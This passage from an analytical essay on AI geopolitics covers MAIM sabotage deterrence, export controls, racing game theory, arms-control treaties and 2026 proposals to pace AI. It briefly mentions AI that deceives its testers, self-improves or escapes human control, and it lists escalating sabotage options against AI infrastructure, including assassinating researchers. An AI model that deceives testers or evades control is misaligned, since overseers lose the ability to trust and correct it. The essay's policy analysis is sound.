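Goldstein and Salib also suggest that a weak state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by exploding a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own territory. No missile defence could stop that. But explosions in a remote desert might produce too little soot to make the threat believable.

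### Supply cut-offs, sabotage and strikes

A rival could try to slow the leader's growth instead. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In September 2026 Dario Amodei urged it to keep these restrictions. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted action against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

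These controls cost exporters sales and invite retaliation. China could respond by withholding magnets, since it makes nearly all of the ones robots need. If that delayed American robots by a year while China's output doubled, China would double its output relative to America's. The embargo would work only until the United States had built its own magnet plants. Export controls also fail if governments don't stick to them. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its own, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

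Taiwan is the most dangerous point in the supply chain because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could slow American AI, but China would also lose access to those chips, and the United States might go to war to break the blockade.

Sabotage is cheaper and easier to deny. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists actions that China might take against American AI, from the mildest to the most severe:

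- cyberattacks on data centres and training runs;
- covert damage, such as paying local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables;
- frequent assassinations of leading researchers;
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid;
- small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure;
- nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across much of the country.

Past sabotage has mostly caused delays. The computer worm Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within about a year. Delaney counts a campaign as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months. If industry doubled every year, a six-month delay would leave the United States with about 30% less output than it would otherwise have had, but still ahead of a rival that had been two years behind.

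Sabotage also has to come early, because once an AI can run factories, its owner can keep copies in many places, and an attack on one data centre won't destroy them all. Spying may be a better option for a country only slightly behind, since its spies can steal a trained model. Theft does less to close an industrial gap, because the country would still have to build physical plant such as steelworks.

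Missile strikes could destroy a data centre in minutes, but they could also start a nuclear war, because the United States would have no reliable way to tell whether a long-range missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Strikes also may not end a programme. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly expanded its effort to build nuclear weapons.

Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack the leader in AI, because Russia has little chance of catching up. China can hope to follow the leader closely, so it has something to lose by going to war. An all-out war could set back the leader's industry by years, but it would expose the attacker to nuclear retaliation, and countries that stayed out could keep automating.

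### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose keeping the peace through the threat of sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, each state refrains from trying to dominate the others with superintelligence because it expects its rivals to disable any such project first. Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage and escalate if the project continued, with strikes on data centres as a last resort.

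Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison also shows the danger of retaliation, because Iran answered the 2026 attack with missiles and drones across the Middle East even though it had no nuclear weapons.

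A threat works best when the other side knows what will trigger it. Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI progress has no event as clear as a nuclear explosion. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a large number of AIs design their own successors. They add that vague threats can also deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying the threshold, and no one has taken down the American power grid.

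This reply is only partly convincing. A cyberattack that blacked out the country would be obvious, even if the exact threshold was vague. But an AI company can give its models a slightly larger share of the research every month, and no single increase would seem to justify a war. Delaney calls this salami-slicing.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals can't observe each other's progress reliably enough for deterrence to work. A government might miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce it. They are right about the source of the problem, but a policy of attacking when governments see danger makes each mistake more harmful.

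Critics also disagree about how much time rivals would have to respond. David Abecassis, who has written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. An industrial explosion would take even longer, so a rival that missed the AI breakthrough would still see the factories being built.

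Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND question whether a rival's threat to destroy a state's AI project would deter that state. They argue that the state would lose the project whether it gave it up or a rival destroyed it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make the riskiest methods less attractive and force the state to spend heavily on protection.

MAIM works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja say data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax. They advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Delaney adds that a government that wanted MAIM to work could put data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and forgo the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker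 cybersecurity would also make the models easier to steal, and few governments would knowingly leave their most valuable technology exposed.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe two ways MAIM could break down. If AI made the projects secure against hackers and saboteurs, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes. And as software improved, states would eventually be able to make progress without huge data centres. They conclude that MAIM could slow AI for a while but not stop it permanently.

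Delaney estimates the probability of three steps, each assuming the earlier ones:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: about 70%.
2. China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months: about 60%.
3. The United States backs down to avoid a world war: about 60%.

Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that MAIM would work. The inputs are personal judgements, but separating the steps shows how the plan could fail. If the first two steps happened and the third didn't, two nuclear powers would be in a growing conflict. On Delaney's figures, the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%.

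### Extending the threat to factories

In principle, a state could also threaten to disable a rival's automated factories. These would be easier to observe than AI research because satellites can detect new steelworks and power stations. The threatening state could set a red line in gigawatts of electricity, and it would have years to respond.

But the threat would be hard to carry out. To keep an industrial base that doubles each year from growing, an enemy would have to destroy almost 6% of it every month. Hackers might halt robots that all ran the same software, but engineers could restore an older copy. To do lasting damage, the enemy would have to go to war and bomb many sites for years.

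Sabotaging a rival's automated factories would be hard to justify. Factories make medicines and houses as well as missiles, and few governments would accept that economic growth was an act of aggression. A government that waited until the factories were dangerous might no longer be able to stop them. The best time for sabotage would be earlier, when the AI that was to run them depended on a few data centres and chip factories.

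A threat against armed satellites seems more practical. They have no civilian use, and destroying one kills nobody. A rival could announce that it would shoot down any new orbital interceptors beyond a certain number, and start enforcing that limit while the network was too small to stop its missiles. Debris would endanger the rival's own satellites and those of other countries, and the leading country might still retaliate. But the red line would be much clearer than one based on AI research or economic growth.

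### Two possible outcomes for nuclear deterrence

Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear deterrence matters more than who wins the race to AGI. If AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner can't rule the world, because its main rivals can still destroy it. If AGI breaks deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because states would take great risks to preserve their arsenals, and if they failed, fear of retaliation would no longer prevent war.

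Even if the loser of a race to AGI kept its nuclear deterrent, the winner would gain a great deal. Nuclear powers generally don't use or threaten nuclear weapons in proxy wars, so the side with better conventional forces could expect to win them. Goldstein and Salib think an AGI superpower might start many more such wars. If the United States lost the race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it probably couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

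The second case is less certain than they suggest. A country that really could disarm all its rivals would be safer from nuclear attack than any great power is today. It would face the greatest danger earlier, while its rivals could still act. Someone who favours racing could argue that a large enough lead would make this period short, but the estimates of building times count against that. Even Pimpale, who thinks escape from deterrence is possible, expects it to take several years.

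Between these two extremes, AI might reduce but not eliminate the damage a country expects from retaliation. That could make its leaders bolder in a crisis and its rivals quicker to launch. This may be worse than either extreme, because both sides could believe they had something to gain by acting first.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine whether racing to AGI serves a country's interests. They begin with the reasoning of those who favour a race, and score each outcome. Only the order of the scores matters.

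| Outcome for your country | Score if you favour racing | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Only your country races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| Only your rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of scores, racing is always better. If your rival holds back, you get 4 instead of 3, and if it races, you get 2 instead of 0. Both countries therefore race and end up with 2 points each, although they would have had 3 each if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

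Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a mutual race because speed leaves less time to make AI safe and increases several catastrophic risks, including preventive war and loss of human control over AI. They lower the score for racing alone because a small lead may not bring dominance. A country might need AI many generations ahead of its rival's, and the rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centres first.

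The revised scores alone don't make racing a mistake. Racing while the rival holds back is now no better than mutual restraint, but if the rival races, a country still scores 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. If a country's decision had no effect on its rival's, any doubt about the rival's intentions would favour racing.

The argument therefore depends on whether restraint by one side makes the other less likely to race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it does. If your rival is certain to race when you do, racing gets you 1 point. If you hold back, your expected score is 3 times the chance that your rival also holds back, so restraint is better if that chance is more than one in three. That threshold is modest, though it would be higher if losing were much worse than the table implies.

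Rendall and colleagues add that China doesn't appear to be racing to superintelligence, but could start if the United States races openly. Their evidence is mostly about AI research. China's lead in robots and magnets suggests that it may be preparing to compete in industrial production, whether or not it is racing to AGI. American restraint in AI might not slow those preparations, although without AGI, Chinese factories would still need workers.

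### What a treaty could limit

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is the closest precedent for an agreement to preserve deterrence. In 1972 it limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The treaty also banned interceptors in space. Each country used its own satellites to verify that the other complied. Both expected a large defence to provoke the other into building more missiles, and neither knew how to build one that would work against a full attack.

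The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2018 President Putin presented Russia's new nuclear weapons, including Burevestnik and Poseidon, as a response to American missile defences. The treaty's history suggests that countries will give up defences that don't work, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would give up effective ones.

Pimpale thinks a leading country would have no reason to sign a treaty that benefited only its rival, and that arms control has worked only when both sides gave something up. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a partial counterexample. The United States could probably have outbuilt Britain and Japan, but it accepted equality with Britain and scrapped ships it was building, partly because Congress didn't want to pay for them. Japan accepted a smaller fleet and left the treaty system in 1936.

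A new treaty could limit several things, some much easier to count than others.

| Limit on | How to count it | What the count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-based interceptors | Satellite photographs of silos | The number of kill vehicles in each missile |
| Armed satellites | Radar tracking and inspection before launch | Weapons disguised as ordinary satellites |
| Robots | Factory output and magnet purchases | Whether they make cars or missiles |
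| Electric power | Satellite images of power stations | What the electricity is for |
| AI chips | Sales records from the few manufacturers | Better software that needs fewer chips |

Interceptors and armed satellites are the best candidates for arms limits. CBO's system needs 7,800 satellites to engage ten missiles, so a country that secretly kept 100 would gain almost nothing, and inspectors wouldn't need a perfect count. A limit on robots or electricity would restrain the industrial explosion, but it would make everyone poorer, and a country could comply while switching more of its factories to weapons production.

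*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the number of calculations used to train a model and track AI chips to enforce the cap. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware, so such a cap would have to fall over time.

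Chip counts also reveal little about what researchers are doing. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies, where they could read internal messages and work logs. This wouldn't require new technology, but the inspectors would learn valuable secrets, so the leading country would give up part of its lead to prove that it wasn't extending it.

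### Why a leader might accept limits

The example of preventive war also shows when the rising country should accept a treaty. If it refuses, it gets 90 of the 100 points if its rival doesn't fight and 30 if its rival does. An enforceable even split is worth 50, so the rising country should sign only if it thinks the chance of war is more than two in three. If the war has the same 5% risk of going nuclear, the expected result of war falls to −20 points, and the rising country should sign if it thinks the chance of war is above about 36%.

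Leading states may therefore agree to limits only if they believe their rivals are dangerous, which gives those rivals a reason to seem more willing to fight than they are. But a leading state could also agree because its lead is shrinking, because it fears losing control of its own AI, or because it would rather spend the money on something else.

Shulman discussed the same tension with 80,000 Hours. He thought even people who strongly favour growth might prefer an economy that doubled every year to one that doubled every month, because politics couldn't keep up with the fastest growth. He compared this to a British prime minister elected in 1800 still being in office today because the next election hadn't happened yet.

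Any country that wanted to slow down for safety would face the argument that letting others go faster was dangerous. Shulman considered this military fear the strongest pressure against slowing down. He therefore thought a significant slowdown would become possible if the great powers could agree on ways to limit that fear. He did not claim that such an agreement was likely, and noted that it would need far wider cooperation than the rules that held back nuclear power in some countries did.

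### Proposals to pace AI in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one signatory, OpenAI's Alex Zhao, who compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Axios notes that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI, so a slowdown would be expensive even without a foreign rival.

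In his September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown and said that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and he asked for continued restrictions on chip sales. China's foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying it could let China overtake the United States.

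Amodei's plan asks China to cooperate in a slowdown that would keep China behind, which is the same weakness Pimpale identified in treaties. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, made this complaint. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the newspaper also supported a safety dialogue and said the United States and China should cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone.

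The two governments agreed in September to open such a dialogue. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the United States also proposed that each side notify the other of certain security incidents involving AI. China's latest safety framework lists several dangers that worry American companies, including AI that improves itself or deceives its testers. But the framework is only guidance. Neither Chinese nor American law gives independent inspectors continuing access to AI companies while they train their models, although Amodei has proposed that American law do so.

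AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the United States could start slowing its AI development alone and seek an international agreement later. It argues that this would slow China's AI development too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from. The argument is plausible while China is behind in AI, but a US slowdown wouldn't slow China's construction of factories.

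According to The Indian Express, Amodei has also proposed checkpoints during AI development that would take effect when a model showed certain dangerous capabilities. The checkpoints could give researchers time for more safety tests, but none of these proposals for pacing AI would limit interceptors or armed satellites.
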